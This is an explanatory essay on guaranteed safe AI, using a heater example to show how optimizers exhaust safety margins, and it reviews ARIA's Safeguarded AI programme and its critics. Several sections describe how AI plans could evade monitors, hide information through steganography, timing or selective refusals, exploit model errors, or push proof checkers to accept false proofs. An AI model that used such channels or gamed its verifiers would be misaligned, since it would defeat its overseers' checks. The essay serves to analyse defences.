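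Fiedler and colleagues propose calculating the safe set from only a maximum rate of change and a maximum measurement error, as in the heater example. If both are correct, every experiment is certain to be safe. The Gaussian process then only proposes experiments, so its mistakes can waste experiments but can't make them unsafe. Guaranteed safe AI separates proposing from checking in the same way. The maximum rate still has to come from outside knowledge, because any measurements used to estimate it must already be safe.

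### When a plan changes its own conditions

Conformal sets, the scenario approach and distributionally robust optimization all require data that represents the conditions in which the chosen plan will run. An optimizer can break this requirement by choosing a plan that changes those conditions.

Suppose engineers recorded the heater's coefficient on 1,146 days, always at outputs of 5 or less, and the highest value was 6.1. The scenario approach then permits an output of 9.84 and certifies, with 99.999% confidence, that the room will overheat on at most 1% of days. But a ventilation fan shuts off when the room reaches 75 degrees, which adds 6 degrees, so the room reaches 85 degrees on an ordinary day with a coefficient of 6. Another million days of data at low outputs would make the certificate look stronger without correcting this error.

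Other people's reactions can have the same effect. *Safe-Ballbot* calibrates its margins on recorded obstacle movements. If the obstacles are pedestrians who step aside or stop when a robot approaches, recordings made without the robot may not represent how they move around it. A controller that found a faster route by driving close to people would increase the mismatch.

Safe Bayesian optimization does better in this respect, because it measures the results of its own choices and moves outwards from those measurements. It still has to predict the result of the next step. The heater's safe set grew from an output of 8 to 9.23 on the assumption that each unit would add at most 7 degrees. With the fan, an experiment at 9.23 would bring the room to 84 degrees.

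Engineers can reduce the problem by repeating the calibration with data from the plans the optimizer chooses. This works well when a brief failure is harmless or a backup controller can take over, but each new kind of plan requires fresh data. Where even one failure would be unacceptable, they have to widen the margin or the ball of distributions in advance. The records contain nothing about the untried conditions, so engineers have to decide how much to widen it from knowledge of the system, such as a wiring diagram that shows when the fan shuts off.

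## Barriers, penalties and safety margins

After engineers decide how far a plan should stay from a safety limit, they have to make the optimizer keep that distance. They can tighten the limit by a fixed margin, penalize plans that exceed it, add a term to the objective that falls steeply near the limit, or directly reward distance from the limit. These methods behave differently in the heater example, where the profit is again 10*x*, the model predicts 20 + 6*x* degrees, and the limit is 80 degrees. Suppose also that the heater's output can't exceed 12.

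### Fixed margins

A fixed margin of *m* degrees replaces the limit of 80 with 80 − *m*. The best output becomes 10 − *m*/6, and each degree of margin reduces profit by 10/6, which is the limit's multiplier. A margin of six degrees gives an output of 9, a predicted temperature of 74 degrees and a profit of 90. The room then stays within the original 80-degree limit as long as the true coefficient is at most 6.67, about 11% above the model's value.

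The optimizer still goes to the edge of what the verifier accepts, but that edge is now six degrees further in. Unlike with the other three methods, the output stays at 9 even if the price of heat rises tenfold.

### Linear penalties

Designers can also drop the limit and charge the system κ for every degree above 80:

maximize 10*x* − κ max(0, 6*x* − 60).

Each unit of output beyond 10 adds 10 to the reward and 6κ to the penalty. If κ is more than 10/6, going further lowers the net reward, so the best output is 10, the same as with the hard limit. If κ is less than 10/6, going further raises the net reward, so the system violates the limit. With κ = 1, it runs the heater at 12 and incurs a penalty of 12, for a net reward of 108 instead of 100. The predicted temperature is then 92 degrees.

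*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general rule that the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions if the penalty factor is at least as large as the largest multiplier. The heater example shows that the factor should be strictly larger. At exactly 10/6, every output from 10 to 12 yields 100 after the penalty, so the safe output scores no better than the others. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) makes the weaker claim that solutions of the constrained problem also solve the penalized one, which is true even when the factor equals the largest multiplier.

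The rule can fail when profit has several peaks. Suppose a more powerful heater has a low peak at an output of 5 and a high one at 14, where the model predicts 104 degrees. With a hard limit, the best output is 5 and the multiplier is zero, so any positive penalty seems large enough. But a penalty of 1 per degree reduces profit at the high peak by only 24. If profit there is 50 higher than at the low peak before the penalty, the system will still choose the high peak and exceed the limit.

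A penalty that grows with the square of the violation always permits some violation. If the penalty is ρ times the square of the excess temperature, the heater exceeds the limit by 0.83/ρ degrees, because the penalty for a very small excess is almost zero. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties like this one generally match the hard limit only as ρ grows without bound.

So a sufficiently large linear penalty returns the optimizer to the original limit, with no slack. This changes if the temperature fluctuates and the system takes the fluctuations into account. One more unit of output then adds 10 in profit and 6κ times the probability that the room is too hot. At the best output these are equal, so

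probability of exceeding the limit = (10/6)/κ.

A penalty ten times the multiplier leads to a 10% chance of overheating, and a penalty a thousand times the multiplier leads to a 0.1% chance. If the fluctuations are normal with a standard deviation of one degree, the system keeps 1.3 degrees of slack in the first case and 3.1 in the second.

Choosing κ is harder when an AI system learns by trial and error. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) warns that a small penalty leads the learned policy to ignore the constraints and a large one makes it too cautious. According to *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021), large penalties also tend to cause rapid oscillation and frequent violations. This may be because the slope changes so sharply at the limit. In the heater example,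 with a penalty ten times the multiplier, an extra unit of output adds 10 just below the limit and subtracts 90 just above it. A learner that takes steps in proportion to these slopes approaches the limit in small steps, crosses it, and then takes a step back nine times as large.

### Logarithmic barriers

A *logarithmic barrier* adds a term that falls without bound as the slack approaches zero:

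maximize *cx* + μ ln(60 − 6*x*).

Here *c* is the profit per unit of output, 60 − 6*x* is the slack in degrees, and μ sets the barrier's strength. At the maximum the slope is zero:

*c* − 6μ/(60 − 6*x*) = 0, so the slack is 6μ/*c*.

With *c* = 10 and μ = 10, the slack is 6 degrees and the output is 9, the same as with the fixed margin. If someone rescales the objective so that *c* = 100, perhaps by recording profit in a currency worth a tenth as much, the slack falls to 0.6 degrees and the output rises to 9.9. With the true coefficient of 6.3, the room's temperature then rises from a safe 76.7 degrees to 82.4, although nothing about the factory has changed. To keep the same slack, the designers would have had to multiply μ by ten as well.

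Boyd and Vandenberghe compare the barrier to a force that pushes away from each limit and weakens in inverse proportion to the distance. The solution lies where this force balances the pull of the objective. Complementary slackness then holds only approximately, because each limit's slack times its multiplier equals μ instead of zero. A barrier therefore leaves the least slack at the limits with the largest multipliers, the ones the optimizer would gain most from exceeding.

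Optimization software often uses such barriers, but it uses them to find the solution on the boundary. An *interior-point solver* starts from a solution with slack in every limit, maximizes the objective plus the barrier, then reduces μ and repeats. For a concave objective and convex limits, the barrier lowers the objective by at most μ times the number of limits, so the solver stops once this product is below a chosen tolerance. Boyd and Vandenberghe typically divide μ by 10 or 20 each round. In one of their examples, with 100 limits, μ falls from 1 to one hundred-millionth. For the heater, that final μ would leave a slack of six billionths of a degree.

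A designer who wants the barrier to provide a safety margin therefore has to stop the solver early, at a chosen μ. Research on safe reinforcement learning mostly tries to remove that margin. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) treat the slack that a fixed barrier leaves as a bias that lowers reward. Their barrier recedes as the agent approaches the limit, so the agent still gets there, but gradually. Each training update may use up only a fraction of the remaining cost allowance before a penalty applies. If that fraction is one half, ten updates can use up 99.9% of the allowance.

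The number of measurements needed can be a reason to stop early. In *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) use a barrier to tune a system whose limits they can only measure with noise. They choose each step so that, with high probability, it uses at most half of the remaining slack. Near the limit, a small measurement error changes the barrier's force considerably, so the method needs more measurements there. For convex problems, their bound on the number of measurements grows roughly with the sixth power of the accuracy required, so getting twice as close to the optimum could take about 64 times as many.

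### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* governs how a system may move over time. It is a function *h* of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state the controller has some action for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The controller must then always choose such an action. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all.

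Suppose a controller adjusts the heater minute by minute, with *h* = 80 − *T* for a room temperature of *T* and α(*h*) = 0.1*h*. The room may warm by up to 6 degrees a minute at 20 degrees, by 1 degree a minute at 70 and by 0.1 at 79. If the room starts at 20 degrees and the controller always warms it as fast as the rule permits, the slack *h* after *t* minutes is 60e^(−0.1*t*), which is 22 degrees after ten minutes, 3 after half an hour and 0.15 after an hour. The temperature gets arbitrarily close to 80 degrees but never reaches it.

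Some earlier methods required *h* never to fall anywhere in the safe set, which would have prevented a cold room from warming. Ames and colleagues deliberately allowed this closeness because they wanted the least restrictive condition that still guarantees safety. Their paper also describes a filter that changes a performance controller's action as little as possible to satisfy the inequality. If that controller is designed to maximize profit, the filter will let it hold the room just under the limit.

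The rule provides some protection against modelling errors, because *h* is negative outside the safe set and the inequality requires it to rise there. Suppose the room warms 0.2 degrees a minute faster than the model predicts. A controller that uses its full allowance settles where 0.1*h* + 0.2 = 0, which is 2 degrees above the limit. With α(*h*) = *h*, the overshoot would be 0.2 degrees, but the room could approach the limit ten times as fast. This correction requires a working thermometer and time to act, so it can't help with a single irreversible output.

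The guarantee also requires that a suitable action exist in every state. If the radiators stay hot after the heater shuts off, a room at 79.9 degrees may pass 80 whatever the controller does. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, warn that engineers who use a function in such a controller without checking this condition may make unjustified safety claims. In the radiator example, adjusting α would not help. The engineers would have to change the equipment or choose a smaller safe set that accounts for the radiators' heat.

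### Rewarding slack

Since a profit-seeking system uses up its slack, designers might reward it for keeping some. Suppose they keep the hard limit and add a reward of *r* for every degree of slack, so the objective becomes 10*x* + *r*(60 − 6*x*). If *r* is below 10/6, the best output is still 10. If *r* is above 10/6, the best output is zero and the factory gets no heat. A logarithmic barrier avoids this jump because each further degree of slack adds less reward than the one before.

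Another solution is to cap the reward, for example by giving 2 per degree for the first six degrees of margin and nothing beyond that. The best output is then 9. The cap has the same effect as a penalty of 2 for every degree by which a plan falls short of a six-degree margin. The table compares the methods before and after profit per unit rises tenfold.

| Method | Predicted temperature, profit 10*x* | Predicted temperature, profit 100*x* |
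|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 6 degrees | 74 | 74 |
| Penalty of 2 per degree above 80, no hard limit | 80 | 92 |
| Logarithmic barrier with μ = 10 | 74 | 79.4 |
| Hard limit, reward of 2 per degree of slack | 20 | 80 |
| Hard limit, same reward for at most 6 degrees | 74 | 80 |

A capped reward is more flexible than a fixed margin. If a hospital needs a room at 76 degrees during a cold spell, a fixed margin of six degrees rules that out, while a capped reward permits it if the benefit is large enough. But a large enough benefit can also lead the optimizer to give up the whole margin. A designer could combine the two, with a small fixed margin that applies however large the benefit is and a capped reward for staying a few degrees further from the limit.

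### When computed slack becomes the target

The system is rewarded for the slack that the model computes, which may differ from the real slack. Suppose the temperature limit is 80 degrees and there are two heating plans. The first earns 90, and the model correctly predicts 74 degrees. The second earns 88 and would heat the room to 95 degrees, but the model predicts 40 because someone has entered a closed vent as open. A verifier with a six-degree margin accepts both, and an optimizer that maximizes only profit happens to choose the safe plan. With an uncapped reward of 2 per degree of slack, the safe plan scores 90 + 12 = 102 and the dangerous one scores 88 + 80 = 168, so the optimizer chooses the dangerous plan because the model's error inflates its slack.

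With the reward capped at six degrees, the safe plan scores 102 and the dangerous plan scores 100, so the optimizer chooses the safe plan again. The cap doesn't rule out the dangerous plan, which would win if it earned 93. But the system no longer gains from finding plans whose predicted slack is implausibly large.

Computed slack can mislead even when the model is correct. Lin and colleagues prove that engineers can change a control barrier function's values at any finite number of states inside the safe set, to any positive numbers, and still have a valid barrier function for the same set. A higher value therefore doesn't mean a safer state, although the sign still shows whether a state is safe. For example, if a room must not exceed 80 degrees, both 80 − *T* and (80 − *T*)e^(*T*/20) are positive below the limit and zero at it, but the second function is larger at 70 degrees than at 40.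 An AI system rewarded for a high value of that function would choose 70 degrees over 40. Lin and colleagues propose instead measuring how much of the available control a system needs to stay safe, which doesn't depend on the choice of function.

### Specifications that a system can fully meet

Dalrymple and colleagues cap the specification's score "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". A cap is necessary for this but not sufficient. For example, a score of 1 − e^(−*s*/10), where *s* is the slack, never exceeds 1, but more slack always raises it. If the score instead reaches 1 at six degrees of slack and stays there, the system gains nothing by adding more.

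This creates a dilemma for graded margins. If every plan within the limit fully satisfies the specification, the system has no reason to keep any slack, and a separate profit goal will push it to the limit. If more slack always earns more, the system has a reason to exploit the model's errors. The capped reward limits both problems, but the designers must set the cap and the price of slack based on how large the model's errors are and how much profit is at stake.

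Designers can reduce the pressure toward the edge by capping the performance goal. If the factory needs a profit of only 90, every output from 9 to 10 is good enough, and the system can choose 9, which leaves the most slack. A cap also weakens the motive for drastic plans. If an AI that schedules power-grid repairs has to complete 95% of them on time, and an ordinary schedule achieves that, the AI gains nothing by taking control of the grid. But the motive returns if the AI has to maximize its probability of meeting that target, because more control might raise the probability from 99% to 99.9%. Requiring a probability of at least 99% avoids this, as long as an ordinary schedule can reach it.

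### How engineers set safety factors

Structural engineers usually multiply the expected load by a *safety factor* instead of adding a fixed amount. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) distinguishes this from a safety margin, which is a fixed addition, such as the minimum distance between aircraft. If the heater's designers applied a factor of 1.05 to the predicted warming, the condition would be 1.05 × 6*x* ≤ 60 and the best output would be 9.52, just enough to cover the true coefficient of 6.3. A factor suits errors that grow with the load, as this one does.

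NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) applies the factor of safety to the *limit load*, the greatest load that engineers expect in service. NASA calls any strength beyond this requirement the margin of safety. If a beam has a limit load of ten tonnes and a factor of 1.5, it must bear 15 tonnes. A beam that bears 18 has a margin of safety of 18/15 − 1, or 20%. An optimizer that minimizes weight would reduce this margin to zero, but it could not reduce the beam's strength below the 15 tonnes that the factor requires.

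The usual safety factor for aircraft is 1.5. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace it to US Air Corps requirements of the 1930s. Engineers based it on seeing that aircraft built to roughly this factor were flying safely, not on a single calculation. Many spacecraft use 1.4, which began with a booster for the X-20, a planned US Air Force spaceplane. The lower factor was mainly meant to save weight, and engineers compensated with other safeguards, such as adjusting the ascent on launch day. Zipay and colleagues estimate that reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 in aircraft saves only about 4% of structural weight.

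A similar history would be hard to build up for AI-generated plans. The safety factor of 1.5 rests on long experience with similar aircraft, while an AI system may propose plans unlike any that people have carried out. Stronger optimization can also make an old safety factor too small, because small flaws may greatly weaken an optimized structure, as they did with some of Cohen's Mars entry shells.

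### Small errors and wrong models

Engineers disagree about what a safety factor is for. Hansson lists five sources of failure that it is meant to cover in standard accounts: higher loads than expected, weaker materials, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing and human error. Zipay and colleagues say it covers unexpected loads, excessive bending and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed, but not mistakes in the structural analysis or the mathematical model.

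The two views are closer than they look. Spare strength can compensate for a shortfall whatever its cause, so a structure with a safety factor of 1.5 will often survive a 10% error in the analysis, though with less strength left for a storm. Zipay and colleagues mainly warn engineers not to rely on the factor to cover such errors. They also reject the common belief that a factor of 2 makes testing unnecessary, since a high factor can't make up for a misunderstanding of how a structure carries its load. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, defend safety factors for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate, and regard probability calculations as a complement.

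In the heater example, a six-degree margin covers either of two modeling errors alone but not both together. With that margin and an output of 9, the room reaches 76.7 degrees if the true coefficient is 6.3 instead of 6, which is still within the limit. Suppose instead that the coefficient is 6 but the model omits a ventilation fan that shuts off at 75 degrees, and that losing the fan warms the room by 6 degrees. The room reaches only 74, so the fan keeps running and the temperature stays within the limit. If the model has both errors, the room passes 75 degrees, the fan shuts off, and the temperature rises to 82.7, which is over the limit. No temperature margin would protect workers from carbon monoxide if the specification omitted it.

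People may also use up a margin after designers set it. Hansson mentions that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. An operator who sees that the room has never come within three degrees of the limit may decide that a six-degree margin is wasteful.

Because calculations may be wrong, Hansson recommends adding separate barriers that don't depend on them. Even if an analysis showed that a ship was almost certain not to sink, a good engineer would still include lifeboats. For the heater, the equivalent is a mechanical switch that cuts the power at 78 degrees, whatever temperature the model predicts.

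## How guaranteed safe AI designs respond, and what critics say

Besides a safety proof, advocates of guaranteed safe AI propose cautious world models, monitors, backup controllers and limits on the AI's freedom to choose among solutions. They designed most of these to guard against faulty models or untrustworthy AI systems, so how well each one works against an optimizer that seeks the boundary of the safe set is a separate question.

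### World models that leave some things open

Nora Ammann, who co-authored the position paper and now directs ARIA's programme, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The defence relies on overapproximations, such as the model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50.

Such a model can assign probabilities to behaviours where good statistics exist. Elsewhere, it can use *nondeterminism*, which means listing the possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities.

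The difference matters when a plan can influence the uncertain quantity. Suppose the heated factory has a drying machine that adds 3 degrees when it runs, and the rest of the world model is correct. In past records, workers ran the machine on one day in 200. If the specification permits a 1% risk of overheating, a probabilistic model based on those records would allow an output of 10, because it predicts that the room will pass 80 degrees on only 0.5% of days. But the factory produces more goods to dry when it has more heat, so at an output of 10 the workers run the machine every day and the room reaches 83 degrees.

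A nondeterministic model treats "on" and "off" as possible without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then requires 20 + 6*x* + 3 ≤ 80, so the highest permitted output is 9.5. The factory loses 5% of its profit, but the room stays within the limit no matter how the plan affects the workers.

The optimizer still goes to the edge, so the list of behaviours has to be complete. If the machine can actually add 5 degrees, the room reaches 82 at an output of 9.5.

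A sound model solves the boundary problem, but the framework doesn't require one. Dalrymple and colleagues call for conservative overapproximation only "if feasible". They rank world models from level 0, which means no model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited. The model doesn't have to be formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical laws until level 4, so a level 3 model could contain a coefficient of 6 that should be 6.3.

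One of Ammann's examples shows how an abstraction can be useful without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But the springs have no certified error bound, as Ammann acknowledges, so a more thorough search might find strokes that work only in the simulation.

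### Runtime monitors

For uncertified models, Ammann proposes a *runtime monitor*, which compares the model's predictions with sensor readings while the system operates. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, a more cautious controller takes over.

Suppose an operator slowly raises the heater's output from zero. The true coefficient is 6.3, so at output *x* the room is 0.3*x* degrees warmer than the model predicts. With a tolerance of one degree, the monitor reacts at an output of 3.3, when the room is at 41 degrees. With a tolerance of three degrees, it doesn't react until the output reaches 10, when the room is at 83.

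A monitor has an advantage over error rates from ordinary operation because it tests the model on the plan the optimizer chose. But it needs time between the first sign of an error and the harm, and an optimizer that uses up the slack also uses up that time. In the earlier example, the ventilation fan shuts off at 75 degrees, which adds 6 degrees to the room. Every reading may match the prediction until the room reaches 75. The temperature then starts rising towards 81, and the backup has to act before it passes 80. A plan that peaked at 74 would not have triggered the fault.

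Monitors also miss anything their sensors don't measure, such as carbon monoxide in a factory with only thermometers. If a plan cools the thermometer instead of the room, the readings may agree with the prediction while the room overheats.

Switching a system off is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where it would be unsafe to disable the controller while the car is moving. Such a system needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state.

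### A simple controller behind an advanced one

The *black-box simplex architecture* pairs an advanced controller, which may be an AI system that nobody understands, with a simple baseline controller as a backup. The verifier only has to show that the system stays *recoverable*, meaning that the baseline controller could still bring it back to safety. It doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe.

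Suppose the baseline controller turns the heater off, after which the hot radiators warm the room by up to 3 more degrees. The room is then recoverable at any temperature up to 77. The advanced controller can warm it by at most one degree a minute, and the verifier predicts the temperature two minutes ahead. At 75 degrees, the verifier predicts at most 77, so the advanced controller continues. At 76, it predicts up to 78, so the baseline controller takes over after one more minute. By then the room is at 77, and it peaks at 80.

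An advanced controller that maximizes profit will now push towards the edge of the recoverable region. That edge also comes from a model. If the radiators actually add 5 degrees, switching at 77 lets the temperature reach 82.

Even so, the architecture makes the boundary easier to check. Each prediction starts from a fresh measurement and covers only two minutes, so errors have little time to accumulate. Engineers could also never test every plan that an advanced AI might produce, but the claim about the radiators concerns one simple controller, which they can test many times, including close to the limit.

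The advanced controller still determines the state in which the baseline takes over. It might start running the heater in short bursts because that earns more, and the bursts might leave the radiators hotter than in any test. Engineers therefore need to test the baseline from the states that the advanced controller reaches.

Andrew Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. His *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is one of the two main critiques that Ammann answers. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough, because the operator can verify the system again at the end of each period and switch to a safe mode if verification fails.

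This reply needs another condition because optimizers push to the edge of the safe set. A plan verified for one hour could end with the room at exactly 80 degrees and the radiators still hot, so that no action could keep the room within the limit during the next hour. The proof for each period therefore has to show that the period ends in a state from which the system can stay within the limit.

### Proof that a solution is unique

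Critics worry that a highly intelligent AI could hide dangerous effects in a solution that passes verification, for example through *steganography*, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking content. Ammann proposes that the AI should also have to prove that its solution is the only correct one. It could then choose only between giving that solution and declining to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information.

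This prevents the AI from picking a harmful solution out of many acceptable ones. It doesn't prevent boundary-seeking, because the only solution may be at the boundary. The heater has a unique most profitable permitted output, which is 10, where the room overheats. In the earlier example with 1,000 dangerous plans, "the most profitable plan that the verifier accepts" describes only one plan if all the profits differ. That plan is dangerous 74% of the time, even if the AI that finds it is completely honest.

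Designers can avoid this by setting a different task that also has only one answer. For example, they can ask for the output with the most slack among those that earn at least 90. That output is 9, which brings the room to a safe 76.7 degrees. The uniqueness proof then limits the AI's freedom, and the wording of the task keeps the plan away from the edge.

Some tasks, such as sorting a list of numbers or adding them up, have only one solution. An optimization problem has at most one best plan if the permitted set is convex and the objective is strictly concave, which means concave with no straight stretches. If two plans tied for the best score, the plan halfway between them would also be permitted and would score higher, so neither would be the best.

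Most engineering and creative tasks have many solutions. Countless programs compute the same function, and a theorem can have many proofs. In the genetic code, an average of about three DNA triplets stand for each amino acid, so roughly 10⁴⁷ DNA sequences can encode a given protein of 100 amino acids. Requiring an exact optimum may not help in practice, because engineers usually accept a solution that is close enough. If a plan has 100 settings, and any combination of ten values for each keeps the plan close enough to the optimum, the AI can still choose among 10¹⁰⁰ plans.

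A tie-breaking rule, such as taking the alphabetically first correct program, makes the answer unique by definition. But the AI would have to prove that every earlier candidate fails, which could be far harder than proving that one program works.

Ammann therefore suggests a weaker version that caps the *entropy* of the choice, a measure of how much information it carries. A choice among eight equally likely solutions carries three bits. This cap can reduce selection. If an independent rule lists eight plans before the AI sees them, and each has at most a 0.135% chance of being dangerous and passing the verifier, the chance that the AI can pick such a plan is at most 8 × 0.135%, or about 1.1%. For 1,000 plans, the same formula gives 135%, so it guarantees nothing. If the AI draws up the list itself, it can fill it with plans that exploit the model's errors.

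The cap should limit the number of possible answers as well as the average information. An AI that gives a standard answer 99.9% of the time, and otherwise chooses freely among a million plans, has an average entropy of only about 0.03 bits.

A commenter on Ammann's post asked how much economically valuable work has solutions that someone could prove both sound and unique. No one in the discussion gave an estimate. Another commenter pointed out that an AI might also convey information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. An AI that can decline any of 1,000 questions can convey up to 1,000 bits through its choices of which ones to answer.

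### Doubts about the world model

One commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI argued that good engineering can limit the remaining errors to mismatches between the world and the model or between the world and the specification.

Dickson's central objection is that a proof applies to a simplified model, and the real world may differ from it. For instance, engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software would run correctly, but no proof covered the physical landing. Ammann accepts that every model is imperfect but replies that a sound one still supports a valid conclusion. Every other approach to AI safety also depends on assumptions, and this one at least makes them explicit so that people can inspect them.

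The reply works for models that give bounds, but not for those that give best estimates. If a coefficient of 6 is wrong, writing it down makes the error easier to find but doesn't make it less dangerous.

Dickson also argues that a proof would need detailed data about the starting state of the world. According to Ammann, this is true of exact predictions but not of bounds. If the room may start anywhere between 15 and 20 degrees, the verifier can assume 20.

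Ammann applies the same reasoning to viruses. Dickson claims that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require a molecular simulation of the whole body. Ammann proposes instead to compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. Because the test relies on a bound, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only infection, so toxins that act outside cells would need a separate test.

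Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the position paper took shape, is more sceptical. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be tight enough to be useful. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, replies that every branch of engineering simplifies the world enough to make its problems solvable. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave.

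This reply works well for chips because their makers control nearly everything about them. A factory full of workers is harder to bound, and a national economy much harder. Ammann largely accepts this, and recommends the approach for well-understood areas without chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite such closed areas to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite powerful general AI to argue that they are urgent. Ammann hopes that many narrow applications will together protect society, though this does not explain how to make a general assistant safe.

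Hatfield-Dodds also thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. Still, the objection suggests that the word "guaranteed" is too strong, as another commenter observed.

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that nobody can reason formally about the parameters of a large AI model. Ammann mostly agrees but replies that the verifier doesn't need to, because it checks the AI's outputs against a separate world model.

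The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich makes the most general objection: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". He argues that a proof would require a perfect measure of everything people don't know. Ammann treats this as a specification problem and replies that designers can define which states are unacceptable in a particular setting without defining safety in general.

That reply doesn't fully answer Dietterich, whose objection applies at least as much to the world model. A bound doesn't have to measure ignorance perfectly if it errs on the safe side, but in an open world nobody can show that the list of possible behaviours is complete, and a strong optimizer tends to find situations that nobody listed. Ammann's approach works where engineers can restrict the environment enough to make a complete list.

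Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But an AI might predict the results of its own plan without a model that people could audit. Predicting the results of one plan accurately also doesn't give a bound that holds for every plan a search might find.

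### Doubts about the specification

Even a perfect world model can't correct a specification that leaves something out. Dickson doubts that anyone will build a provably safe DNA synthesizer, or a drone with a strong guarantee of never harming people. Omohundro responds that the synthesizer could have a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might approve. The proof then only has to show that the machine makes nothing else.

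Like other lists of permissions, this one limits an optimizer to what people have examined, but the board would have to approve each new drug before the machine could make it.

For other systems, Ammann gives several replies to the worry that formal specifications won't match what people intend. Specifying which states to avoid is easier than specifying everything people want. With black-box simplex, the verifier can check recoverability instead of a broad notion of safety, although someone still has to define the safe states the system should return to. People can also read and criticize an explicit specification.

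Ammann's most relevant suggestion is to have narrow AI systems search for surprising consequences of a specification before anyone relies on it, when finding a gap does no harm. This gives good protection only if the search is about as strong as the later search for profitable plans.

Some specifications would be especially hard to test this way. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7. Those at level 4 use logic for their overall structure but neural networks to recognize certain human concepts. A planner could exploit mistakes in these networks just as it exploits mistakes in other learned models.

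### What ARIA's programme now targets

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to demonstrate the full design in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. In November 2025 it dropped the plan's £18 million machine-learning phase, in which a non-profit would have developed specialized AI for the task. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to modelling and verification tools instead.

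According to the programme's web page, ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains an adviser.

Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 also drops the programme's earlier political aim of building agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers, because timely international agreement now looks less likely. The thesis focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity and moving to energy, transport, medical devices and other physical systems as the tools mature. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

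Software avoids much of the difficulty with world models. The rules of a programming language can state exactly what each instruction does, so a proof doesn't depend on a measured coefficient. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified software for vehicles including a crewed helicopter withstood attacks by expert teams. But a proof about source code doesn't cover errors that a compiler introduces or information that leaks through the hardware.

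The main obstacle used to be the labor required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals. AI is making such work much faster. In a 2025 test with 12,504 specifications, general-purpose language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny and 27% of those in Lean.

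The programme's call warns that AI proof search, particularly reinforcement learning, will put strong pressure on proof checkers to accept false proofs, so it invites teams to verify the checkers themselves. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI systems find it much harder to exploit a trusted checker than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A trusted checker protects against invalid proofs, but it would still accept a valid proof that a system meets an incomplete specification.

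The programme relies mainly on staged attacks to find gaps in specifications. According to the call, a specification may be incomplete, and its description of possible attacks may omit real ones. Teams therefore work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, an independent *red team* tries to break the result for one week, and the teams spend the last week reviewing what it found. Under its revised thesis, the programme also funds tools to help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions.

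These measures are meant to find the kinds of gap an optimizer might exploit, but they don't limit the optimizer. The thesis includes no requirement for safety margins sized to the strength of the search, or for comparisons between optimized and randomly chosen solutions. A red team looking for security holes might also overlook a program that is secure but does its job badly, like the one that always returns an empty list.

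Two of the call's example projects show what a proof about an AI agent could cover. The first would give each agent explicit permissions for tools, files and network connections, and prove that the agent can't exceed them even if an attacker has taken it over. The agent could still use every permission it has, so people would have to judge whether the permitted actions could combine to cause harm. The second would prove that every output passes through a chain of filters. The proof wouldn't cover whether the filters judge correctly, and an agent that can retry many times may find an output that they wrongly accept.

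Getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard", Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting teams to apply. This difficulty will matter more if the programme moves on to power grids and medical devices, where world models again depend on measurements and on how people behave.
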